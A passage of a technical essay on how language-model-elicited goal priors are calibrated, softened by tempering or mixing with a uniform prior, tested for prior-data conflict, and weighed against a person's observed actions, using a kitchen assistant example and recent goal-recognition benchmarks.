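More information about a person doesn't always improve calibration. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated the probability that a learner would get the next step of a problem right. It overestimated by 0.325 on average with a simple prompt and by 0.468 with extended context. A designer who adds a paragraph about someone's habits should therefore check that the probabilities improve.

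Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite short videos of real kitchens, filmed from the cook's viewpoint, and had it list ten possible next actions. They repeated this five times per clip and compared ways of combining the lists. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the rankings put the true action among the top ten most often, but it gave the worst-calibrated confidence in the first choice, while a single run gave the best. These probabilities are closer to a posterior than a prior because the model's input included the person's movements, but using pairwise comparisons probably risks poor calibration for both.

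The best elicitation procedure can also depend on the model. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), sampled probabilities were better calibrated than stated ones for GPT-4.1-mini but worse calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano.

Comparisons with daily activities mostly test simulated people rather than elicited probabilities. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* compares simulated people with ordinary routines and, as a stricter test, with a survey of Philadelphia households during a heatwave in July 2024. The researchers kept the survey answers out of the simulation. Simulated daily activities correlated with the survey at 0.349 when the simulated people had no real data to draw on, and at 0.836 when their prompts included time-use data from normal days. On a normal day, the simulated workers without data hardly worked and spent much of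 the day on basic needs. The simulation framework drives behaviour by such needs, so it may explain this error more than the language model's knowledge does.

Language models show a similar gap between general patterns and actual frequencies when they predict purchases. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim et al., 2026) tested models against an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodles, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced how choices changed between conditions reasonably well. But none predicted the number of packets bought better than a baseline that used the overall human distribution and ignored the conditions. A language model might likewise be right that people make more tea in the morning but wrong about how often they make it.

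### Confidence in an estimated frequency

A prior of 0.70 for pasta doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. The designer can ask the language model for an interval, such as 0.65 to 0.75, that should contain the true frequency with 95 percent probability. Once the assistant starts learning the household's own habits, a narrow interval implies that a few unusual evenings should barely change the prior.

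In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for estimates and 95 percent intervals on 400 questions about population statistics, covering personality traits, health and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6 percent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5 percent. In the nine models that could reason before answering, more reasoning effort produced somewhat wider intervals but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage.

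In a preliminary experiment, access to web search made the estimates of two already accurate models significantly worse. The models also gave consistently low estimates on questions from an American health survey, where their median estimate was 18 percent and the median true value was 40 percent.

These questions were about population statistics, not one person's goals on a particular evening. But estimating how many of 1,000 people in a kitchen want pasta is a similar task, so designers should distrust the interval around a language model's answer.

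In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of health conditions. The distributions were about as accurate as estimates from five randomly chosen records, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Combining the models' distributions with real data still tended to give better results than combining the data with an uninformative prior.

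If goal priors were equally informative, a designer could treat the language prior as equivalent to five evenings of observations: 3.5 with pasta, 1.25 with tea and 0.25 with the plants. If the person then made pasta on four of the first ten evenings and tea on the other six, the probability of pasta would be 0.50 and that of tea 0.48. An interval of 0.65 to 0.75 for pasta would make the prior equivalent to about 320 evenings, and pasta would still be at 0.69 after the same ten evenings. If the person continued in the same proportions, tea would catch up with pasta only after about 720 evenings, or roughly two years.

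### Errors that language models share

Asking a language model the same question many times reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't remove an error that every answer contains. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) used language models to supply priors for regression, a statistical method that predicts a quantity such as a house price from features such as floor area. A model estimated how strongly each feature would affect the outcome and how uncertain that estimate was. They found that most of the error was common to every answer.

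The models' errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers and across paraphrases of the prompt, and at 0.89 to 0.99 between models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. Much of the shared error arose because the models misread the task and estimated how each feature relates to the outcome by itself, rather than its effect with the other features held fixed, as regression requires. Removing this component lowered the correlations between models to between 0.09 and 0.78, except in a test with random effects, where they stayed high.

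Language models could share errors about goals because they learn from similar text. If people rarely write about watering plants, every model may underestimate how often people do it. Comparing two models' probabilities is still worthwhile because a large disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right.

Treating a model's repeated answers as independent evidence inflates confidence. Suppose five answers each make pasta 2.8 times as probable as tea. Averaging the log odds keeps the odds at 2.8 to 1, while multiplying the odds gives 172 to 1, even though the repeated answers add no new information about the household.

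Zou and Liu also tested the priors on 18 regression problems chosen by a fixed rule, each with only 20 data points. Centring the prior on the language model's estimates clearly improved predictions on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4 percent, worsened them on four, by 8.8 to 57 percent, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four harmful cases used synthetic data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated. The tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, so a stronger one might do better.

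The researchers then compared two ways of limiting the harm. The first was a hard rule that used the language model's estimates only if they were closer to the effects estimated from the data than zero was. This rule failed on an air-quality dataset, where the estimated effects were so large that even a poor prior passed. The second was a mixture of the language model's prior and a weak conventional one, weighted by how well each explained the data. Across all tests, the mixture's error was at most 7.5 percent above that of the best available option, compared with up to 13.9 percent for the hard rule.

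In the kitchen example, the designer could start such a mixture with equal weights on the language prior and a uniform prior, instead of deciding outright whether to trust the language model. If the person waters the plants on the first evening, the weight of the language prior drops to 0.13, because it gave that goal a probability of only 0.05, while the uniform prior gave it 0.33.

### Goals that language models choose for themselves

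A language model can also choose its own goals, and its choices might seem to show which goals it would predict for people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models, each run 50 times, in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, without being told which to make, and then tried to guess its recipe.

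People tended to try many potions and learn their recipes gradually. GPT-5 usually found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely succeeded and always favoured the first potion on the list. The table shows the average entropy of each player's choices in bits, where choosing all six potions equally often would give 2.58. A second version of the test prompted three of the models to act as the human participants, who were university students.

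| | Own choices | Acting as participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.41 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| Centaur | 2.03 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.17 | – |

These results don't show that the models would predict people's goals badly. A model that brews one potion 144 times might still accurately estimate how often people choose each one. The researchers never asked the models for that estimate. The version with acting instructions comes closest to prediction, but the researchers collected one choice at a time, a procedure that often gives distributions that are too narrow.

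The study gives a reason to ask the model how often people have each goal, rather than what it would do in this kitchen. The model's own choice may have little to do with the person who lives there.

### Recalibrating a prior

If labelled episodes show that a prior is consistently too confident or too cautious, the designer can correct it without changing the language model. The simplest method is temperature scaling, a form of tempering. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales:

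new q(goal) ∝ q(goal)^(1/T)

Setting the temperature T above 1 flattens the prior, and setting it below 1 sharpens it. With T = 2, the kitchen prior becomes 0.54 for pasta, 0.32 for tea and 0.14 for the plants. The designer picks the T that gives the best average log score on the labelled episodes, then checks it on other labelled episodes.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs relatively little data. If the kitchen prior is already right, 100 independent episodes are enough to estimate the exponent 1/T to within about 0.3 of its correct value of 1, with 95 percent confidence. At one episode per evening, a single home would take more than three months to provide them, and by then the home's own goal counts would make a better prior. Temperature scaling is therefore more useful before deployment, with episodes pooled from many homes.

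*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) shows that recalibration can work well for people new to the system. A small neural network, which is not a language model, predicted a cook's next action from two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data. It was right 40 percent of the time, but its confidence was much higher, with a calibration error of 0.403. The researchers fitted the correction on four people and tested it on four others, repeating this with three different splits. Temperature scaling cut the error to 0.071 without changing the accuracy. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape from stated to corrected confidence, cut the error to 0.039.

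Gaus and colleagues applied isotonic regression only to the most probable action. That is enough to decide when a device should act, but Bayes' rule requires a probability for every goal.

Temperature scaling can't change the order of the goals by probability. In the household where plants are slightly more common than pasta or tea, it can at best flatten the prior until it is uniform. Correcting the order requires separate data on each goal, and rare goals need the most data.

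Conformal prediction adjusts an interval or a list of goals so that it contains the truth as often as intended. Hobor and colleagues set aside 30 percent of each model's answers and divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval. They then widened the intervals for the remaining answers by the factor that would have covered about 95 percent of the errors in the set-aside answers. This brought coverage close to 95 percent for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. It did not change the estimates, so the intervals around badly biased estimates became very wide.

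For goals, the method produces a list instead of an interval. To make a list that contains the true goal at least 90 percent of the time, the designer would:

1. Collect n labelled episodes and note the prior probability of the true goal in each.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. On a new evening, list every goal whose prior probability is at least that high.

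The method needs at least 9 labelled episodes for a 90 percent target and 19 for a 95 percent target. With so few, the cutoff is the lowest probability in the set, so one unusual episode can make the lists much longer. More episodes make the cutoff more stable.

The resulting list has no probabilities, so it can't replace the prior in Bayes' rule. Its guarantee also holds only on average over situations like the labelled ones. For the two types of household described earlier, a list containing only pasta would meet a 70 percent target across the population. But it would contain the true goal on 95 percent of evenings in the first type of household and only 45 percent in the second.

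## When observed behaviour should overrule the prior

Recalibrating a prior requires labelled episodes, and an assistant has none on its first evenings in a new home. If the person then does something the prior made improbable, the assistant has to weigh this behaviour against a prior that nobody has checked. Bayes' rule weighs the two correctly if the prior and the likelihood are both right, but either may be wrong.

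### How many contrary actions it takes

The argument for applying Bayes' rule without modification assumes that the true goal is on the list, that the goal prior matches how often people in this situation have each goal, and that the likelihood matches how often people with each goal act as this person did. If these assumptions hold, the posterior also matches the true frequencies. An assistant that let behaviour overrule the prior sooner or later than Bayes' rule does would get a worse average log score, so adding a rule such as "believe the person after three contrary actions" could only make its inferences worse.

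Bayes' rule already determines when behaviour wins. Each contrary action divides the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the number of such actions that brings two goals to even odds is:

n = log(prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio per action)

In the kitchen example, the prior odds are 14 to 1 for making pasta over watering the plants, and each step toward the balcony is 8 times as probable if the person wants to water the plants as if they want to make pasta. The formula gives 1.27 steps to even odds, so watering becomes the more probable goal on the second step. Raising the prior odds a hundredfold, to 1,400 to 1, increases the result by only 2.2 steps, to 3.48, so watering becomes more probable on the fourth step.

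The formula counts only steps toward the balcony, but people on their way to the plants sometimes step elsewhere. With the kitchen's likelihoods, 10 percent of their steps go toward the stove, which cancels a step toward the balcony, and 10 percent go toward the hall, which leaves the odds unchanged. Each step therefore counts, on average, as 0.7 of a step toward the balcony, and at odds of 1,400 to 1 the assistant should expect to wait about five steps. If the balcony is only four steps away, the person will usually reach it before the wait is over.

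### Softening a prior that is too sharp

Suppose the language model underestimates how often people water plants. It assigns prior probabilities of 0.70 to pasta, 0.2995 to tea and 0.0005 to the plants, when the correct figures are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The prior odds of pasta against the plants are then 1,400 to 1 instead of 14 to 1.

Such errors are most likely for rare goals. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, argue that prior information about a distribution's centre and spread can be substantial, but that prior information about its tails, the improbable values far from the centre, is very weak. Yet the tails matter most when the prior and the data conflict. In a goal prior, the rare goals correspond to the tails. A language model may be roughly right about how likely pasta is compared with tea, yet have no good basis for putting the plants at one evening in 20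 rather than one in 2,000.

One remedy is tempering, which raises the prior to a power between 0 and 1. This multiplies the logarithm of the prior odds by that power, and so reduces the number of contrary steps needed to overrule the prior by the same factor. With a power of 0.5, odds of 1,400 to 1 become 37 to 1, and two contrary steps are enough.

Medical statisticians use a related method called the power prior. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it for a new trial that follows an older one. The analyst raises the likelihood of the older trial's data to a power between 0 and 1, then multiplies the result by an initial prior. The older data have no effect at a power of 0 and count in full at a power of 1. A language model supplies no data set to discount, so the designer has to temper the probabilities it outputs.

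The other remedy is to mix the language prior with a uniform one:

new prior = (1 − w) × language prior + w × uniform prior

Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) developed this idea for trials that reuse data from earlier control groups, in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), the weight w can be read as the probability that the outside information is irrelevant to the current case. In the kitchen example, w is the probability that the language model's prior for a typical evening is irrelevant to this household.

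The table compares the two remedies, using a power of 0.5 and a w of 0.1. The losses are in bits of average log score before the person acts, relative to a prior with the true frequencies.

| | Sharp prior | Tempered | Mixed with uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of pasta against the plants | 1,400 | 37 | 20 |
| Steps until the plants overtake pasta | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the plants after two steps | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
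| Loss if people water plants on 5 percent of evenings | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Loss if the sharp prior was right | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last row shows only a small loss from softening the prior, but it measures that loss before the person moves. If the sharp prior is right, people water the plants on 50 of every 100,000 evenings, and on 32 of those their first two steps are toward the balcony. On about 1,000 other evenings, people who want pasta or tea take the same two steps by chance. After those steps, both softened priors make watering the plants the most probable goal, which is wrong about 30 times for every time it is right. The sharp prior gives watering the plants the correct probability of 0.03.

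Mixing also limits how extreme the prior odds can get, which tempering doesn't do. With three goals and a w of 0.1, mixing keeps the odds at or below 28 to 1 whatever the language model's answer, so two steps are always enough to overrule the prior. If the language model's odds are 1.4 million to 1, tempering with a power of 0.5 still leaves an assistant waiting for four steps. Tempering also flattens the odds between all the goals, including those that the actions can't separate. It cuts the odds of pasta against tea from 2.3 to 1.5, while mixing cuts them only to 2.2. Mixing is therefore the better choice if the language model is good on common goals and bad on rare ones.

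The weights in a mixture also change as the person acts. Two steps toward the balcony have a probability of 0.22 under the uniform prior and about 0.01 under the sharp one, so they raise the uniform prior's weight from 0.10 to 0.70. *From priors to performance* (2026) notes in its overview of such methods that the analyst fixes the power of an ordinary power prior in advance, whereas the new data update a mixture's weight.

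The shape of the prior also matters when the goal is a quantity. Suppose a language prior for the number of places someone is laying at a table is a normal distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the person's actions point to 6 with the same uncertainty. The posterior is centred on 4, which is implausible under both the prior and the actions. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review 50 years of work on this problem in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, and explain that normal distributions typically produce this kind of compromise, whereas with heavier-tailed distributions the posterior follows one source and wholly or partly discounts the other as the conflict grows. With a Cauchy prior, which has very heavy tails, centred on 2 with a scale of 1, the posterior would peak at about 5.5.

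### Learning how far to trust the prior

The designer can let the assistant learn the power or the weight instead of choosing it, but one evening is not enough for this. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) studied power priors whose power is unknown and has a Beta prior. In their example, two trials of the same pair of drugs had risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the distribution over the power barely moved. They proved that if the power starts with a uniform distribution, even unlimited new data in perfect agreement with the old would raise its average only from 0.50 to 0.60.

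Conflicting data can drive the power to zero, but agreement has little effect on it. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that the power goes to zero in the limit if there is any discrepancy. Pawel and colleagues suggest why agreement has so little effect: each data set counts as one unit of information about trust, and there are only two data sets. By the same reasoning, fifty steps on one evening show what the person wants that evening, but they are a single piece of evidence about how good the prior is. An assistant therefore has to learn how far to trust the prior from many evenings with confirmed goals.

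The assistant can then come to trust the language prior on rare goals only because it predicted common ones well. Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.10 on the uniform prior and 0.90 on the sharp language prior, and over ten evenings the person makes pasta seven times and tea three times. The weight of the uniform prior falls below 0.001, because the language prior predicted pasta and tea so much better. On the eleventh evening, it again takes four steps to overturn the inference that the person is making pasta. But even if the person waters the plants on 5 percent of evenings, ten evenings without watering have a probability of 0.60, so those evenings are weak evidence that the language prior is accurate for plant-watering.

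A single evening of plant-watering at the start would have raised the weight of the uniform prior from 0.10 to 0.99, so the error eventually corrects itself, but only after the assistant has been slow at least once. Setting a minimum weight for the uniform prior is a simple safeguard. With a minimum of 0.05, two steps are enough on the eleventh evening. In Zou and Liu's tests on regression problems, a mixture of this kind limited the harm better than an all-or-nothing rule, which also supports keeping some weight on both priors.

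### Actions that the likelihood misreads

The second premise is that the likelihood is right. Someone who wants pasta may walk to the balcony for reasons that the Boltzmann model treats as noise. They may have turned the wrong way, wrongly believe that the saucepan is drying out there, be picking basil on the way to the stove, or be waiting for a flatmate to finish using the stove.

Suppose people who want pasta or tea also have an errand on the balcony on 5 percent of evenings, and then walk there just as purposefully as someone who wants to water the plants. If the goal is pasta, the probability of two steps toward the balcony rises from 0.01 to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.0415. The likelihood ratio in favour of the plants falls from 64 to about 15, and with the ordinary kitchen prior their posterior falls from 0.77 to 0.45.

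Further steps towards the balcony barely raise the probability of the plants, because each step is as likely on an errand as on the way to the plants. The likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 20, and the posterior for the plants never rises above 0.51. At prior odds of 1,400 to 1, no amount of walking would make the plants as probable as pasta. The overturning formula no longer applies, because it assumes that each step is new evidence, whereas here all the steps follow from one decision to go to the balcony. A different kind of action, such as filling the watering can, could settle the matter.

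Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, criticise the Boltzmann model for assuming that a person's choices are independent. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats each day on route A as a separate random mistake. Their model assigns probabilities to whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. Under this model, four days on route A make it likely that the person has a habit of taking it. In a cooking game, it predicted real players' behaviour far more accurately than the Boltzmann model.

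The players' goal was known in that experiment. An assistant that made the same mistake when inferring a goal would give behaviour too much weight. It would treat four walks along route A as four independent signs that the person wants something on that route, when a single habit could explain them all.

The remedy is to add the missing explanations to the model and sum over them. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) does this for people who may misunderstand a robot. It calculates the joint probability of each goal and each mental model the person might have of the robot, then sums over the mental models to get the probability of each goal. In the kitchen example, the designer would pair "make pasta" with "believes the saucepan is on the balcony" and give the pair its own prior. Someone has to think of the explanation first, and a language model could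 propose candidates, as it does for goals.

A wrong likelihood can also give behaviour too little weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 tests of planners with limited foresight included a network-security task with 20 possible goals. After a quarter of the actions, the stronger of two Boltzmann baselines ranked the true goal first in 94 percent of problems but gave it an average probability of only 0.09. If the other 19 goals shared the rest equally, the true goal was less than twice as probable as any of them, so a language prior that favoured a wrong goal by 2 to 1 would have reversed a ranking that was nearly always right. The researchers' own algorithm ranked the true goal first less often at that stage, in 65 percent of problems, but gave it an average probability of 0.56. They attribute the higher probabilities to modelling randomness in a person's planning instead of in each action,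 which lets a few actions provide substantial evidence.

### When contrary actions pass for noise

A designer who doesn't know how purposeful a person is can have the assistant infer the rationality parameter β along with the goal. This works well with a uniform goal prior, but a strong prior lets the assistant dismiss whatever the person does as noise, by inferring a low β.

Suppose β has two possible values. With probability 0.9, the person is purposeful and the likelihoods are the usual 0.8 and 0.1. With probability 0.1, β is zero and each of the three moves has probability 1/3. The table shows the results under the sharp prior when every step is toward the balcony.

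| Steps | Plants, β known | Plants, β inferred | Probability that the person moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

After four steps straight to the balcony, the assistant concludes that the person probably wants pasta or tea and is wandering. Someone who wants to water the plants is 8 times as likely to take each step as a purposeful cook, but only 2.4 times as likely as a cook who moves at random. Watering the plants therefore becomes more probable than pasta after six steps instead of four.

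The goal prior also affects how purposeful the person appears. After two steps, the probability that the person is moving at random is 0.23 under the ordinary kitchen prior and 0.54 under the sharp prior. The more strongly an assistant's prior favours usual goals, the less rational a person with an unusual goal appears to it.

Bobu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all the probability falls on a β of zero, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot ignores the person. In one of their examples, a demonstrator moves a cup while keeping it away from a person's body, a preference the robot doesn't consider. The robot infers low values of β and spreads its belief almost evenly over all the preferences it knows. That result is sensible, but it depends on their uniform prior. With a strong language prior, the same low values of β would leave the assistant nearly certain that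 the goal is pasta.

Inferring β has a better record where a robot only needs to predict movement. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) compared it with two fixed values of β in simulations of a robot avoiding a pedestrian. All three did about equally well when the robot's model explained the person's motion. When the model left out the person's goal or an obstacle they were avoiding, inferring β gave safer and more efficient paths. A low β indicates that the robot's predictions are poor, which is useful for keeping its distance, but it doesn't identify the goal, which an assistant needs in order to help.

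The speed of detection matters in both cases. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021), which also uses two values of β, examines how long such a predictor takes to detect that a person isn't pursuing the modelled goal. In the kitchen example, random movement becomes the more likely explanation after the second step.

If the assistant infers that a person wants pasta but is moving at random, it should not be confident that they want pasta. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low under every hypothesis, the robot can ask for clarification or disregard the input. For an assistant with a strong prior, disregarding the input is more dangerous than asking, because only the person's behaviour could reveal that the prior is wrong.

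### Testing for a conflict

Statisticians can test directly whether data are surprising under a prior. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) uses the prior predictive distribution, which is the probability that the prior and the likelihood together give to each possible observation. The p-value is the total probability of all observations that are no more probable than the one that occurred. In one of the paper's examples, the prior for a success rate is a Beta distribution that puts most of its probability below one half. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of 0.000117, a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

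The test should use a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the hypotheses and nothing else. In the kitchen example, this summary is the number of steps toward the balcony minus the number toward the stove. Two steps toward the balcony give a difference of 2, which has a probability of 0.04 under the ordinary kitchen prior. Only a difference of 1 is less probable, at 0.03, so the p-value is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. Under the sharp prior, the p-value is 0.01.

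A low p-value doesn't prove that the prior is bad. Evans and Moshonov show for a normal model that, as data accumulate, the p-value settles at a level that reflects how far out in the prior's tails the true value lies. People water their plants on one evening in 20, so the p-value for someone doing so will end up near 0.05 under the ordinary kitchen prior, even if that prior is exactly right. A designer should check whether low p-values occur more often than the prior predicts, which again means comparing many evenings.

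The test also can't show whether the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Two steps toward the balcony are surprising under the sharp prior, but that could be because the prior gives the plants too little probability or because the likelihood leaves out errands. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* makes the general point that priors, the assumed form of the likelihood and a model's structural assumptions can each conflict with the data or with one another.

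Evans and Moshonov therefore recommend checking the likelihood first, since testing the prior makes no sense if the likelihood has failed. They prove that once the summary is fixed, the probability of the remaining details of the data doesn't depend on the prior, so those details can be used to test the likelihood alone. Suppose a person takes two steps toward the balcony and two toward the stove. Under the kitchen's model, all six orders of these steps are equally probable, whatever the prior. If recordings show that people nearly always take the balcony steps first, the steps aren't independent, and changing the prior won't correct the model's error.

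Some methods build the test into the prior. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) mentions a proposal to set the power from a p-value for compatibility between old and new data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a mixture that gives the vague prior the smallest weight at which the test no longer signals a conflict. With a threshold of 0.05, two steps toward the balcony would raise the weight of the uniform prior from 0 to about 0.08 and the posterior for the plants from 0.03 to 0.63. The advantage is that the language prior stays unchanged on ordinary evenings. But the method mildly double counts the two steps, using them first to loosen the prior and then to update it. It also loosens the prior even when the likelihood is at fault.

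### Whether to side with the person or the pattern

Some of the disagreement over language priors is about what an assistant owes the person it helps. One reason to trust behaviour is that the actions are this person's own, while the prior describes people in general. Errors in the prior also affect the same people every time. If a household drinks its tea with salt, as many people in Mongolia do, an assistant with a prior drawn from English-language text will keep treating the habit as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that even well-meant help for someone with a poor plan can reduce that person's autonomy.

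Trusting the prior can help an assistant catch mistakes that people would want caught. The same paper argues that machines must not take people's failures as evidence that they never wanted to succeed. Suppose someone making tea reaches for the salt, which is next to the sugar in an identical jar. Suppose also that 10,000 people want sugar in their tea for every one who wants salt, and that one in 100 people in each group reaches for the wrong jar. Reaching for the salt is then 99 times as probable for someone who wants salt as for someone who wants sugar, but sugar is still the likelier goal by about 101 to 1. An assistant that inferred the goal from the action alone would usually be wrong in this case.

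Now suppose the assistant mentions that the jar contains salt, and the person uses it anyway. Perhaps 95 in 100 people who want salt would do this, but only 1 in 1,000 people who want sugar would. This second action therefore has a likelihood ratio of 950 in favour of salt, and salt becomes the more likely goal by more than 9 to 1.

The person reaches for the same jar both times, but the second reach is much stronger evidence because the person now knows what is in it. This removes the main reason someone who wanted sugar would have reached for that jar. A designer who wants an assistant to respect people's choices and still catch their slips can do both by modelling what the person knows in the likelihood. Weakening the prior in every case would make the assistant defer more to the Mongolian household, but also to everyone who has picked up the wrong jar.

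## Whether language models give way to contrary behaviour in tests

When a designer asks a language model directly what the person wants, the model itself has to weigh the prior against the person's behaviour. Tests have produced evidence of two opposite errors. The model might keep naming pasta however many steps the person takes toward the balcony, which researchers call anchoring or entrenchment, or it might abandon a good prior after one ambiguous step.

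### More evidence, same accuracy

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* reports the result that looks most like anchoring. The researchers gave four language models planning problems, each with a list of candidate goals and some or all of an agent's actions in their original order. They kept a random 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the actions in 429 problems, and every action in another 163.

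The problems come from four standard planning domains. In Blocks World, the goals are towers of lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals per problem. Campus has short plans and only two candidates. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and Dock-Worker Robots has very long plans. These last two domains each have about seven candidates.

The researchers asked for a probability for every goal, then the goal or goals tied for first place, and then an explanation. They counted an answer as accurate if the true goal was among those in first place. Because listing more tied goals makes an accurate answer more likely, they also reported precision, which gives an accurate answer less credit the more goals it includes.

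The baseline was a program that counts landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, if block A must end up on block W and doesn't start there, someone must stack A on W. The program ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions. The table gives percentages for all four domains together.

| | Accuracy, 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
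|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 | 39 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 | 28 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 | 16 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 | 3 | 24 |

GPT-OSS, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, beat GPT-5.4, then the company's frontier model, however much of the plan they saw. In Blocks World, GPT-OSS reached 98.9 percent accuracy when it saw every action. Qwen 3.5, an even smaller model, often returned no answer. GPT-4o was about as accurate with the whole plan as with a tenth of it. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o kept relying on knowledge from its training, while GPT-OSS could integrate new evidence.

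### Whether GPT-4o was anchored

GPT-4o's accuracy in Blocks World stayed nearly constant as it saw more actions, but it narrowed its choice of goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, it ranked an average of 5.3 goals joint first. These included the true goal 43.5 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for a random choice of that many goals. With every action visible, it ranked an average of only 2.0 goals joint first, and these included the true goal 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. GPT-4o was therefore using the additional actions, though not well.

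The overall rise in precision, from 16 to 32 percent, supports this but is slightly inflated by a change in the mix of problems. Campus problems, on which GPT-4o was always accurate, made up 3 percent of the problems with missing actions and 9 percent of those with none missing. If the mix had stayed the same, precision would have risen to about 28 percent.

It is also unclear what GPT-4o would be anchored to. Most of the problems are about stacking blocks, where a language prior should be close to uniform and so favour no goal strongly.

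Poor tracking of the state of the world would produce the same flat curve. When every action is visible, carrying them out in order gives the final arrangement of the blocks, which only a few candidate goals match. A model that loses track of the arrangement partway through can't make this comparison, and each additional action is another chance to lose track. GPT-5.4 made this kind of error in one problem, where it was shown every move but described an entirely wrong ten-block tower in its explanation. In Dock-Worker Robots, where full plans average 52 actions, GPT-4o did about as well as chance, with an accuracy of 36 percent when shown a tenth of the actions (chance is about 32) and 25 percent when shown all of them (chance is 26).

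GPT-4o also tended to favour the first goal on the list, which would keep some of its answers the same whatever the agent did. Nothing in the prompt indicated that actions might be missing. Some models detected that the visible actions could not be the complete sequence, and in one such case GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score.

The answer format may explain part of the gap between models. The researchers asked for scores before the explanation so that written reasoning could not influence them. But GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, so it evidently reasoned at length before scoring. GPT-4o produced about 900, little more than it needed to list the goals and explain its choice. The researchers have not yet tested asking for reasoning before scores, so GPT-4o's curve might be flat because the model had no chance to write out its reasoning first.

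Stronger evidence for the tracking explanation comes from household problems, where everyday expectations do exist. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person searching a simulated home. A language model translated each story into a starting state and a list of actions. A program then carried out the actions, skipping any that were impossible, and recorded the state after each one. The language model answered the question from this record. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to goal questions, which have two options.

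| | Reasoning from the story | Reasoning from the program's record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 89.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 42.0 | 68.7 |

The models had the same knowledge of household life in both columns, so anchoring on that knowledge can't be the main reason for the low scores in the first. But part of the gain may come from the record's format, because it marks which objects the person has seen, and many goal questions depend on that. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of the remaining errors, from this benchmark and a similar one, and found that 27 were errors of reasoning. In one, Karen leaves chips in a microwave and GPT-4o infers that she was looking for them. This is a mistake about the likelihood, and GPT-4V also made it on questions like the one about Mary.

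Somewhat newer models still have difficulty inferring preferences from behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named about 63 percent of people's preferences between options and 52 percent of their preferences about the order of steps. The behaviour was shown visually, so some of the errors may be perceptual.

### Swapping the plausible goal

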